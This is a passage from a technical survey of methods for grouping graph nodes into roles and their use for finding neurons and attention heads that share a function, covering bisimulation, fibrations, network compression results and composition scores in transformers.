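Browet and Van Dooren never build the full $n \times n$ matrix $S_k$, since only a few directions matter. They store an $n \times r$ matrix $X_k$ whose product $X_kX_k^\top$ approximates $S_k$. In each round they put $X_1$, $\beta AX_k$ and $\beta A^\top X_k$ side by side and keep the $r$ strongest directions of the result. For a fixed $r$, the time per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. They show that the procedure converges, at least when it starts near the solution, if $\beta$ is small enough and the strength of the directions drops clearly after the $r$-th.

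They tested it with $r = 10$ on random graphs with known roles. Each pair of nodes got an edge with high probability if the role matrix had an edge between their roles, and with low probability otherwise. For a graph of communities and for a block cycle, the method recovered all the roles when the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.6 and 0.4, it split some roles in two. It did worse on a graph where adding one edge to the role matrix would have made two roles identical. On that graph, it misplaced some nodes at 0.7 and 0.3, and its coarsest grouping merged the two roles even with less noise.

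### Noise and recovery guarantees

When edges are missing or extra, the rank jumps, usually to the number of nodes. Marchand and colleagues therefore look at singular values, which measure how strong each independent direction of a matrix is. An ideal graph with $q$ roles and full rank has $q$ non-zero singular values. They show that noise moves each of these by at most the largest singular value of the noise itself. The next singular value, which is zero without noise, stays below a limit that depends only on the part of the noise that doesn't line up with the roles. If the roles are strong enough, the singular values still drop visibly after the $q$-th, and the position of the drop gives the number of roles.

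In Marchand and colleagues' example, a noisy block cycle with four roles, the drop still came after the fourth value. It was larger in the similarity matrix than in the adjacency matrix, and it was about $10^4$ in the bigger of two graphs, compared with $10^2$ in the smaller one. Their analysis assumes small noise, and they have no precise lower bound on the strength of the weakest role, so they can't predict how many wrong edges a particular graph can tolerate.

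Barbarino, Noferini and Van Dooren (2021), in *Role extraction for digraphs via neighbourhood pattern similarity*, prove a stronger result for random graphs. They assume that a stochastic block model generated the graph, with $q$ roles whose sizes all grow in proportion to the number of nodes $n$. The edges are directed, unweighted and independent, and the probability of an edge from role $a$ to role $b$ is $f(n)\,\theta_{ab}$, where $\theta_{ab}$ is fixed and $f(n)$ sets how dense the graph is. The result requires $n f(n)$, which is roughly the number of edges per node, to grow without limit, so it does not cover graphs whose nodes still have about ten edges each as $n$ grows.

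Under these assumptions, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix separate into large ones due to the roles and small ones due to chance. The large ones grow at least in proportion to $(n f(n))^2$ and the small ones at most in proportion to $n f(n)$, so the ratio between them grows with the graph. In a large enough graph, the number of eigenvalues above the gap equals the rank of the matrix $[\Theta\ \Theta^\top]$, the table of $\theta_{ab}$ placed next to its transpose. If that matrix has full rank, this number is also the number of roles. Otherwise there are more roles than large eigenvalues, and the user has to try several numbers of clusters and compare the errors.

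In the full-rank case, Barbarino and colleagues also prove that the share of misplaced nodes, even in the worst role, falls at least as fast as $1/(n f(n))$. They checked this on a three-role cycle, giving edges probability 0.6 where they follow the cycle and 0.4 elsewhere. Averaged over 60,000 random graphs, the error followed the curve $3/(10n + 24)$, with $10n$ nodes in each role, which is about 2.4 percent with 100 nodes per role and 0.6 percent with 500.

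These numbers are reassuring for fairly noisy graphs, but three roles of equal size are an easy case. The proven upper bound on the error grows with the fifth power of both the number of roles and the ratio between the largest and smallest role. The result also assumes that the graph has roles to find, so it can't be used to decide whether a block model describes a given graph well.

It is unclear from the two analyses how much the longer patterns help. Marchand and colleagues prove that, in undirected graphs, every extra round makes strong directions stand out more from weak ones, and they recommend a large $k$ and a $\beta$ close to its limit. Their evidence for directed graphs is experimental. In Barbarino and colleagues' tests on directed cycles, ten rounds needed larger graphs than one round to reach a sufficient gap, and the same error curve fitted both. For graphs similar to those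 cycles, counting shared sources and targets may be enough.

### RolX

Another approach describes each node by features of its position, such as its number of neighbours, and then groups nodes with similar features. *Role Discovery in Networks* (Rossi and Ahmed, 2014) calls the results feature-based roles, as opposed to graph-based roles, which come directly from the adjacency matrix. RolX (Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues, 2012) is a well-known feature-based method designed to run without any settings from the user.

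RolX begins with counts of the edges at a node, the edges among the node and its neighbours, and the edges that lead out of this small group. It then adds summaries of the neighbours' features, such as their average number of edges, and summaries of those summaries, until new features stop adding information. The result is a table $V$ with $n$ rows and $f$ columns, which RolX approximates by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

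$$V \approx GF, \qquad G \ge 0,\ F \ge 0$$

$G$ has a row for each node and a column for each role, and each entry measures how strongly the node belongs to the role. $F$ gives the feature values that go with each role. A node can belong partly to several roles, so this method allows for components with more than one function.

To choose the number of roles, RolX treats $G$ and $F$ as a compressed version of $V$ and minimises the total bits needed to store them and correct their errors. More roles take more bits to store but leave fewer errors to correct. In a network of 1,589 researchers linked by joint papers, the total was lowest at three or four roles. Henderson and colleagues interpret the four that RolX found as researchers who connect different groups, members of tight groups, members of long chains, and the mainstream majority. A community detection algorithm found 22 communities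 in the largest connected part of the same network.

Because the features are only counts and summaries, nodes can have the same role without sharing a neighbour or even belonging to the same graph. Ada, Ben and Cleo would all have similar features. Henderson and colleagues tested this on records of internet traffic from two company networks, taken about a year apart. They tried to predict whether a computer mainly handled web traffic, address lookups or file sharing. They learned nine roles from one day of traffic in the first network, trained a classifier on that network's labelled computers, and applied it to the second network without using its labels. The classifier was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for one that used all 373 original features.

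This is direct evidence that a node's position in a graph can predict what it does, and that this link can carry over to a new graph. But the roles had to be matched to functions using labelled examples, and the two classifiers were of different types, which may explain part of the 14-point difference. There was no clear difference between the classifiers when training and test data came from different days in the same network. A server may also be easier to recognise by its connections than a neuron, because the traffic in those records is the work that the computer does.

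### Allowing a margin of error

A third group of methods looks for equitable partitions but accepts small differences in the numbers of neighbours. Scholkemper and Schaub (2023), in *An Optimization-based Approach To Node Role Discovery in Networks*, fix the number of roles and look for the grouping with the smallest total deviation:

$$\left\lVert AZ - Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top AZ \right\rVert$$

Each row of $AZ$ lists how many neighbours a node has in each role, and the second term replaces that row with the average row for the node's role. The value is zero if the partition is exactly equitable.

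Scholkemper and Schaub prove that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so they adapt colour refinement. In each round, their algorithm counts every node's neighbours in each current group, then clusters the nodes by these counts into the chosen number of groups. They tested it on generated 250-node graphs with five communities, each containing the same five roles. Their algorithm recovered the roles more accurately than the other methods, including RolX. Two methods that learn a vector for each node, node2vec and role2vec, found the communities instead, even though role2vec is meant to find roles.

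They also predicted how busy airports are from the network of flights between them. A classifier that used their roles, together with a measure of each airport's centrality, was right 90 percent of the time for Brazil, 74 percent for the United States and 80 percent for Europe. With RolX the figures were 78, 63 and 61 percent, and with each airport's number of connections alone they were 69, 54 and 54 percent. They acknowledge that their method is sensitive to how many connections a node has. In a network with a few very well-connected nodes, it may give each of those its own role and put nearly all the others in a single group.

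Other methods let the user set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead of the number of roles. *Efficient Network Embedding by Approximate Equitable Partitions* (2024) describes one for undirected networks. In the manager example, a tolerance below 1 leaves the four groups of the exact equitable partition. At 1, Cleo's three staff are close enough to Ada's two, so the method finds two groups, managers and staff. At 2, a manager with two staff is close enough to a person with none, so everyone falls into one group.

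The number of groups can change abruptly as the tolerance increases. For a weighted graph with five nodes, *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs* (2026) reports four groups for tolerances below 1, three from 1 up to 13.5, and one at 13.5 and above, so no tolerance produces two groups. *RAwR* (2026) gives a small unweighted example in which a tolerance of 1 reduces five exact roles to three.

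Small differences can also add up. Squillace and colleagues give an example with four nodes whose total weights are 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5. With a tolerance of 0.3, each node is close enough to the next, so a method that links them in a chain puts all four together, although the first and last differ by 0.8. They instead start with a tolerance of zero and raise it in steps. Groups that form at a low tolerance stay fixed, and only ungrouped nodes can form new groups later. This gives two pairs in the example. However, a node that matches an existing group only at a higher tolerance can't join it. Ada and Ben would pair up at zero, so Cleo would remain alone at any tolerance.

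Squillace and colleagues tested this method on eight weighted and eight unweighted networks. In six of the seven weighted networks that REGE could process, no two nodes were exactly regularly equivalent. With a tolerance, the number of groups fell to 59 percent of the number of nodes on average. To measure accuracy, they compared the PageRank, a score for how central a node is based on the links it receives, of nodes in the same group. Their method had the smallest average differences in all seven weighted networks where they could compare it with others. It also processed a network of 1,899 nodes in 47 seconds, while REGE did not finish within three hours.

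The method is faster, but the accuracy results may overstate how well it finds roles. PageRank depends on the total weight a node receives, which is close to what the method matches. Regular equivalence allows nodes with very different totals to share a role, so a method that found it perfectly could score badly. A reduction to 59 percent also leaves fewer than two nodes per group on average, so most of the complexity of the weighted networks remains.

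### What the user must choose

Rossi and Ahmed argue that no single method can be best for every graph, because each method builds in assumptions about the data. The most important choice is therefore what should count as similar. Neighbourhood pattern similarity requires nodes to share neighbours, the tolerance methods require them to have similar totals, and RolX requires them to have similar features. Henderson and colleagues note that one could compute infinitely many features, and that the problem has no definite answer until someone picks a set of them.

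The user also has to decide how fine the grouping should be, by setting either the number of roles or a tolerance. If the graph is large and has clear roles, a gap in the eigenvalues can suggest the number of roles. RolX chooses the number by compression. Squillace and colleagues say that they can't predict how many groups a given tolerance will produce, and recommend other methods to users who need a particular number. Neighbourhood pattern similarity also requires choosing the number of rounds, the number of directions to keep, the clustering algorithm and $\beta$. Barbarino and colleagues leave the best values of $\beta$ and $k$ as an open problem.

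Settings that look minor can greatly change the result. The method of Squillace and colleagues can start with all nodes in one group or with nodes roughly divided by their number of connections. In a network of 241 physicians, with the same tolerance settings, it found 3 groups from the first starting point and 195 from the second.

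## Grouping neurons by their weights

A neuron's output depends only on its inputs, weights, bias and activation function. In a plain layered network, all neurons in the same layer receive the outputs of the previous layer as inputs. Two of them with the same incoming weights, bias and activation function must therefore produce the same output for every input to the network, including inputs that nobody has tested.

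This is the strongest argument for looking for shared functions in the weights alone, because observing the neurons' behavior can only cover the inputs tested. But it applies only to exact matches and doesn't provide a way to score neurons whose weights differ.

### The similarity matrix of a layered network

Neighbourhood pattern similarity extends to weights if $A_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, or 0 if there is no connection. Let $W_\ell$ contain the weights from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one. For a network with an input layer, two hidden layers and an output layer,

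$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & W_2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & W_3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this out, both $AA^\top$ and $A^\top A$ have non-zero blocks only on the diagonal, one for each layer. The block of $S_1$ for hidden layer $\ell$ is

$$S_1^{(\ell)} = W_\ell^\top W_\ell + W_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^\top$$

For two neurons $i$ and $j$ in that layer, this means

$$S_1(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ki}w_{kj} + \sum_m w_{im}w_{jm}$$

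The first sum is the inner product of their incoming weights, and the second is the inner product of their outgoing weights. An inner product is positive when two lists of weights point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones.

Neurons in different layers have a similarity of zero in $S_1$, and it stays zero in every later round. Suppose it is zero in $S_k$, and take $i$ in layer $p$ and $j$ in layer $q$. The outgoing part of $S_{k+1}(i,j)$ adds up terms of the form

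$$w_{im}\,(I + \beta^2 S_k)_{mn}\,w_{jn}$$

with $m$ in layer $p+1$ and $n$ in layer $q+1$. If $p \ne q$, then $m$ and $n$ are in different layers, so the middle factor is zero. The same argument covers the incoming part. In terms of paths, any pattern of steps moves both neurons by the same number of layers, so neurons that start in different layers never reach the same one.

We can therefore cluster each layer separately, which saves a lot of computation, but this method cannot detect when neurons in different layers do the same job.

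The usual way to represent biases as edges is to add a node that always outputs 1 and has an edge of weight $b_i$ to each neuron $i$. If the whole network has one such node, neurons in different layers share a source, and their similarity in $S_1$ becomes $b_ib_j$ instead of zero. Giving each layer its own bias node keeps this similarity at zero.

Within a layer, the inner product is a poor guide to whether two neurons have the same output. In Prabhakar's example, neurons with weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) on two equal neurons both received $4v$. A neuron with weights (5, −1) would too, and all three would always have the same output if they matched in everything else. But the inner product of these weights alone, divided by their lengths, is 0.89 for (1, 3) and (2, 2) and only 0.12 for (1, 3) and (5, −1). It is 1, the maximum, for (1, 3) and (2, 6), although a neuron with weights (2, 6) receives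 twice as much input.

Longer patterns help here. Suppose we leave out outgoing weights, so that the two sending neurons are as similar to each other as to themselves, with similarity $s$. The second round then adds $\beta^2 s$ times the product of the two receiving neurons' total weights, which is $16\beta^2 s$ when each neuron's weights add up to 4. With $\beta^2 s = 1$, the two scores rise from 0.89 to 0.96 and from 0.12 to 0.54.

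The full measure also counts outgoing weights, so two neurons with the same incoming weights can still have a low score. If their outgoing weights are opposite, the two sums in $S_1$ have opposite signs, and the total can be zero or negative.

### Bisimulation

The total weight from each group of equal neurons is what determines the output, so Prabhakar makes it the whole test. She borrows the term bisimulation from computer science, where it describes systems that can match each other step by step. A grouping of the neurons within each layer is a bisimulation if any two neurons $j$ and $j'$ in the same group have

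- the same activation function,
- the same bias, and
- the same total weight from every group $C$ in the previous layer: $\sum_{i \in C} w_{ij} = \sum_{i \in C} w_{ij'}$.

This is an equitable partition in which weights replace neighbour counts and only incoming edges matter.

Neurons in the same group always have the same output. The proof works forwards from the input layer, where each input has its own group and there is nothing to show. Suppose the claim holds for layer $\ell-1$, so that every neuron in group $C$ outputs the same value $v_C$. The total that neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ receives is then

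$$\sum_i w_{ij}v_i + b_j = \sum_C v_C \Big(\sum_{i \in C} w_{ij}\Big) + b_j$$

Any other neuron in $j$'s group has the same sums in the brackets, the same bias and the same activation function, so it has the same output. The claim therefore holds for layer $\ell$, and by induction for every layer.

The weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) therefore give the same total only when the two sending neurons have equal outputs. If the outputs were 1 and 2, the totals would be 7 and 6.

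This dependence on earlier layers makes the definition stricter than it looks. Each input is its own group, so two neurons in the first hidden layer match only if they have the same weight from every input. If no two neurons there match, each of them is also its own group, and two neurons in the second hidden layer match only if they have the same weight from every neuron in the first. Adding up weights therefore makes a difference only after a layer that contains exact duplicates, and a trained network may have none.

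When groups exist, we can build a smaller network, called the quotient, with one neuron per group. The weight from group $C$ to group $D$ is the total weight that each member of $D$ receives from $C$. The quotient gives the same outputs as the original on every input.

To find the best grouping, Prabhakar's algorithm starts with all neurons of a layer in one group and splits them by activation function and bias. It then looks for a group whose members receive different totals from some group in the previous layer, splits it accordingly, and repeats until no such group remains. A split never separates two neurons that some bisimulation puts together, because if their totals match for each of that bisimulation's groups, they also match for any union of those groups. The result is therefore the coarsest bisimulation, which gives the smallest quotient. With $n$ neurons, $m$ weights and $\hat{n}$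 neurons in the quotient, the running time is at most proportional to $\hat{n}(m + n\log n)$. Checking an existing grouping takes time proportional to $m$.

As printed, the algorithm starts with all the inputs in a single group and never splits them, so its guarantee covers only inputs whose values are all equal, such as a completely uniform image. Starting with each input in its own group fixes this. Another option is to group only inputs that are always equal in the data of interest, such as two pixels with the same brightness in every image. This can produce more matches than separate groups, but they only hold for data of that kind.

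### Equal output and equal use

The definition of bisimulation ignores outgoing weights. Prabhakar calls this surprising, since the paths through a network both branch and merge. Structural equivalence on a weighted graph would require two neurons to have the same weight from every source and to every target. Bisimulation is weaker because it ignores the targets and compares only the total weight from each group of sources. Structurally equivalent neurons with the same bias and activation function belong together in a bisimulation, but neurons that belong together in a bisimulation need not be structurally equivalent.

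As a result, a bisimulation can group neurons that later layers use in very different ways. Suppose two neurons always have the same output $v$, and their only outgoing weights are 1 and −1, both to the same later neuron. One adds $v$ to that neuron's total and the other subtracts $v$. The merged neuron has an outgoing weight of $1 - 1 = 0$. We could therefore delete both original neurons without changing anything, but deleting just one would change the total.

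Whether these two neurons have the same function depends on the purpose of the grouping. They calculate the same thing, which is enough if the goal is to make the network smaller. Grouping them would be a mistake if the goal is to explain what each contributes to the answer, as it would be with the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers. A user who needs both kinds of agreement can require the outgoing weights to match as well. Keeping the incoming and outgoing sums separate in the similarity matrix would be safer than adding them.

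### Neurons that agree without matching

Matching weights are sufficient for equal output but not necessary. The simplest exception is a difference in scale. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, its output doubles but its effect on the next layer stays the same. Bisimulation would separate this neuron from an unscaled copy. We can remove this difference beforehand by scaling every neuron's incoming weights to the same length and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.

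Other exceptions are harder to remove. Suppose a hidden layer receives non-negative values $x$ and $y$ from an earlier ReLU layer, and its three neurons output $x$, $y$ and $x + y$. In the next layer, a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and one with weights (0, 0, 1) both receive $x + y$, so their outputs are always equal. But no two neurons in the hidden layer are equal, so bisimulation compares the weights one by one and puts the two neurons in different groups.

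*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies such redundancies systematically. It constructs networks in which the weights of each pair of consecutive layers have no hidden redundancy, but the weights of the whole network do. No method that checks one layer at a time can find all of these redundancies. So although a match under bisimulation proves that two neurons always have the same output, neurons that don't match may also always have the same output.

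### Weighted equitable partitions and fibrations

Boldi, Velarde and Makse extend the idea beyond layers of neurons in *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*. Their graphs can have any shape, and the weights can be anything that we can add in any order and that includes a zero. A partition is equitable if any two nodes $x$ and $y$ in the same group receive the same total from every group $C$:

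$$W(C, x) = W(C, y)$$

If every edge has weight 1, the totals are counts of incoming neighbours, and this becomes the ordinary equitable partition for incoming edges. With real numbers as weights, it gives Prabhakar's condition on totals. The weights can also be tables, as in a convolutional network, which slides small tables of weights called kernels across an image. Each channel is the result of applying such kernels at every position. In the network's graph, the nodes are channels and the weight of each edge is a kernel, so two channels match if, for every group, their incoming kernels from that group add up to the same table.

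A fibration describes the same grouping as a map from the original graph to a smaller one, sending each node to the node that stands for its group. For every edge $C \to D$ in the smaller graph and every node in $D$, the weights from members of $C$ to that node must add up to the weight of $C \to D$. Boldi and colleagues prove that every graph has exactly one smallest quotient of this kind, apart from the names of its nodes. The order of merging doesn't matter, because any exact merging of some of the nodes can be extended to reach the same smallest graph.

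The algorithm is colour refinement with total weights in place of counts. A simple version takes time proportional to the number of edges times the number of nodes. A faster version, which uses the smaller part of each split group to make further splits, takes time proportional to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes. For a network with 1,200 nodes and 267,000 weights, the faster version takes very roughly 3 million steps instead of 300 million.

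Without changes, this algorithm would put all of a neural network's inputs in one group, because none of them has incoming edges. Boldi and colleagues therefore keep input and output nodes from merging. They also add a bias node, so that differences in bias count as differences in weight.

Exact groupings are fragile. In one of their examples, two nodes have edges to each other, both of weight 5, and the nodes merge. A second graph differs in only two weights. One of the edges between the two nodes has weight 6 instead of 5, and the nodes no longer match.

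### Allowing small differences

Both theories have approximate versions. Prabhakar allows biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to a tolerance $\delta$. In her example, two neurons receive weights of 0.8 and 1.0 from a single input, so they can merge at a tolerance of 0.2. The merged neuron can take either weight, which gives two possible reduced networks of the same size. Neither is guaranteed to match the original's outputs exactly.

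Small errors in one layer become inputs to the next, where weights can magnify them. Prabhakar bounds the total error for activation functions that never magnify a difference, such as ReLU. Let $n$ be the number of neurons in the widest layer, $w$ the largest weight (ignoring signs), $p$ the largest number of groups in any layer, and $M$ a limit on the neurons' activity. After $k$ layers, the outputs differ by at most

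$$\frac{(2a)^k - 1}{2a - 1}\,b, \qquad a = nw, \quad b = (pM + 1)\,\delta$$

(Her printed formula has $2/a$, but the steps of her proof give $2a$.) Each layer adds a new error $b$ and can magnify the error it receives by a factor of $2a$.

The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. Take a network with $k = 3$, up to 300 neurons and 150 groups per layer, weights up to 0.1 and activity up to 1. Then $2a = 60$ and $b = 151\delta$, so the bound is about 550,000 times $\delta$. To guarantee outputs within 0.01 of the original, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00000002. Real errors should usually be far smaller, because the bound assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that no errors cancel.

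One can also measure the error of a reduced network directly. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) define the distance between two networks as the largest difference between their outputs over a chosen set of inputs. To calculate it, they join the two networks into one, whose halves receive the same input but have no connections between them. If one half has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one half's output from the other's. The problem is then to find the range of a single network's outputs, for which methods already exist. Xiang and Shao used this to speed up safety checks of the ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to prevent collisions between aircraft.

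This test works with any grouping method. However, it compares whole networks, so a small distance shows only that the merging did little harm overall. Errors from two bad merges could cancel, or the merged neurons might hardly affect the output.

### Why there is no single best approximate grouping

Boldi and colleagues measure tolerance slightly differently. For each node, they list the total weight it receives from each group. Each group's centre is a list of the same kind, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Every node must be within $\varepsilon$ of its group's centre, so two members of a group can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart.

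With a tolerance above zero, there may be no coarsest grouping that contains all the others. Their example has four nodes, $u$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Merging $x$ with $y$ requires a tolerance of 0.1, and so does merging $y$ with $z$. Putting all three together requires 0.2, and any group that combines $u$ with another node requires 4.5. The smallest possible number of groups is therefore

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Fewest groups |
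|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 4 |
| From 0.1 up to 0.2 | 3 |
| From 0.2 up to 4.5 | 2 |
| 4.5 or more | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.15, $y$ can be grouped with $x$ or with $z$, but all three can't form one group because closeness, unlike equality, isn't transitive. Both choices give three groups, but the quotients have different weights. This is a more serious problem for finding components that share a function than for shrinking a network, because the weights don't determine whether $y$ does the same job as $x$ or as $z$.

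Boldi and colleagues suspect that finding the fewest groups is NP-hard, so they use a faster algorithm that isn't always optimal. It picks a node, collects all nodes within $2\varepsilon$ of it and calculates their centre. It drops the farthest nodes until the rest are within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, adds any other nodes that are close enough, and repeats this with the nodes left over. It then recalculates the totals for the new groups and repeats the whole process until the number of groups stops changing.

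The choice of centre can affect the result. On their five-node graph, the algorithm needs a tolerance of 13.5 to put all nodes in one group if the centre is the average, but only 12, the true minimum, if the centre is the point that minimises the largest distance to any member. The algorithm doesn't give two groups on this graph at any tolerance, because forming two requires at least 13, and a single group is already possible at 12.

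### Compressing trained networks

Boldi and colleagues tested their method on three trained image classifiers. Two of them, a plain layered network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and a small convolutional network, recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The third, VGG16-BN, is a larger convolutional network that sorts photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The researchers merged each group of neurons or channels into a single unit, giving it the incoming weights of the group's centre and the sums of the members' outgoing weights. They did not train the networks further after merging.

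| Network | Tolerance | Units left | Parameters left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered network | 0 | 400 (100%) | 100% | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 305 (76%) | 79% | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 169 (42%) | 45% | 79.6% |
| Small convolutional network | 0 | 176 (100%) | 100% | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 166 (94%) | 93% | 98.89% |
| | 0.5 | 18 (10%) | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| VGG16-BN | 0 | 5,248 (100%) | 100% | 94.16% |
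| | 0.30 | 3,610 (69%) | 55% | 91.53% |
| | 0.35 | 3,233 (62%) | 44% | 90.18% |
| | 0.40 | 2,493 (48%) | 28% | 10.0% |

At zero tolerance, all three networks kept all their units because no units matched exactly. With some tolerance, the layered network lost about a quarter of its units and only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, while VGG16-BN lost more than half its parameters and about 4 points. With slightly more tolerance, accuracy fell sharply in all three networks, and at 0.40 VGG16-BN did no better than guessing among ten categories.

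Boldi and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to their criterion, which lets every group fill up to the allowed limit. They say that forming tighter groups and using average weights makes accuracy fall more gradually, but the limit on each node's error no longer holds. Their scaling of distances may also contribute. They divide the distances in each layer by the median distance between its units, and two members of a group can be $2\varepsilon$ apart. At a tolerance of 0.5, a group can therefore contain units as far apart as a typical pair in their layer.

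By the same calculation, units that merge at 0.4 can be up to 80 percent as far apart as a typical pair. They aren't necessarily near-duplicates, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that merged units share a function. Two units with small incoming weights are close to each other even if they do different things, and merging them might be harmless because neither affects the output much. Comparing the results with random merging, or with deleting the units with the smallest weights, would help separate these explanations, but the experiments don't include such a comparison.

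### Whether training produces matching neurons

Training could in principle create or preserve groups of matching neurons, and it certainly preserves exact copies. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping them leaves every weight unchanged. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, therefore adjusts both neurons identically, so they remain copies. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) derives a general form of this result from the fact that neurons in a layer are interchangeable. Each pattern of copies corresponds to a set of weight settings that training can't leave once it is inside.

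Training doesn't reliably preserve matches between neurons that match only under bisimulation. A neuron's outgoing weights determine how it affects the error, so they influence how training adjusts its incoming weights. Two neurons with the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights will usually get different adjustments and stop matching at the next step. Training reliably preserves exact matches only between structurally equivalent neurons, and networks that start from random weights have practically none of these.

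Training would therefore have to make different neurons more alike. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) suggests a possible cause. Networks usually learn from small random batches of data, which makes the updates to their weights noisy. The paper hypothesizes that this noise, combined with symmetries such as the interchangeability of neurons, biases training towards networks that are simpler than their size allows. It also notes that some of the effects it discusses can occur without symmetry.

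Velarde, Parra, Hashemi and Makse address the question more directly in *Emergence of fibrations, compression, and symmetry breaking in artificial neural networks* (2026). According to Boldi and colleagues, this companion paper defines approximate groups for layered networks, merges them by averaging their weights, and studies how the groups emerge during training. In the three image classifiers, no units matched exactly by the end of training, so any such groups were only approximate.

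## Grouping attention heads by their weights

Neurons in a plain layered network have explicit weights between them, but attention heads influence one another only through the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the stream, so each head has an edge to every head in later layers, which gives GPT-2 small 9,504 edges. Without weights on these edges, we could learn only each head's layer from the graph, because all heads in a layer have the same sources and targets.

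A later head also reads the stream in three ways. Its query weights act on the position it attends from, its key weights act on the positions it might attend to, and its value weights select what it copies. An earlier head's output can affect all three, so the full graph has 28,512 possible edges of three kinds.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the usual weight for these edges. Let head 1 be in an earlier layer than head 2. The product $W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ describes how the output of head 1 affects head 2 through its keys. The composition score compares the size of this product with the sizes of the two matrices:

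$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The query score uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and the value score uses $W_{OV}^{(2)}$. All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and a score is 0 if head 1 writes only in directions that head 2 doesn't read.

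Unrelated heads score above 0 because random directions overlap slightly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) proves that the squared score of two randomly oriented heads averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a stream vector. The chance level for GPT-2 small is therefore about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtract an estimate of the chance level from their scores.

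The score also has no sign. Multiplying a head's output weights by −1 reverses everything it writes but leaves all its composition scores the same. Therefore, these edges can't distinguish a Name Mover from a head that writes the exact opposite.

### Previous-token and induction heads

Elhage and colleagues calculated the scores for a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. Most were close to chance. The exceptions were key connections from one first-layer head to several second-layer heads. The first-layer head mainly attends to the previous token, and the second-layer heads turned out to be induction heads.

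As in the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend to the position after an earlier copy of the current token, where the previous-token head has written information about that copy. They read this information through their key weights. In the two-layer model, they then predict the token they attend to, which lets the model repeat earlier text.

A high composition score shows only that two heads are strongly connected, so Elhage and colleagues also checked what the connection does. Matching a token with itself requires a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues, and the matrices for these connections had them.

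The original diagram of the scores was wrong because the software had rearranged the matrices in a way that changes the norm. The result responded strongly to induction and filtered out other connections. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is just as important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model's wiring is less simple than it first seemed.

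The main finding has held up in other models. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found the same key connection in two-layer models. When he replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, he recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by removing the head. A simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent for the induction head, so that head does more than the rule describes. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examine a connection of this kind in the IOI circuit, from L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) to L5H5.

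However, key connections do not always account for all of an earlier head's effect on a later one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) removed the outputs of the first-layer heads in their two-layer networks but kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed. Accuracy fell to 55 percent, so the first layer must also have supplied much of the content that the second layer copied. The researchers prefer experiments like this to composition scores for establishing which heads are connected.

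### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. Wang writes the squared score in terms of each matrix's separate directions and their strengths (the singular values):

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the earlier head's total squared strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the same for the later head's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these directions. Each GPT-2 small head has 64 directions, so the sum has 4,096 terms. For many of the highest-scoring pairs, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the largest 10 to 100 terms made up most of the total.

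They propose a measure that ignores strength and compares only the subspaces that the heads use. A head's output weights span a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, as do its query, key and value weights. To compare two such subspaces, we find the direction in each that makes the smallest angle with a direction in the other. This is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. We then find the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and repeat until we have $m = 64$ angles. The projection kernel is

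$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The projection kernel of two $m$-dimensional subspaces ranges from 0 if they are perpendicular to $m$ if they are identical. If each subspace is spanned by some of the directions in a shared perpendicular set, every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees, and the projection kernel is the number of directions the subspaces have in common. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, it averages $64^2/768$, about 5.3.

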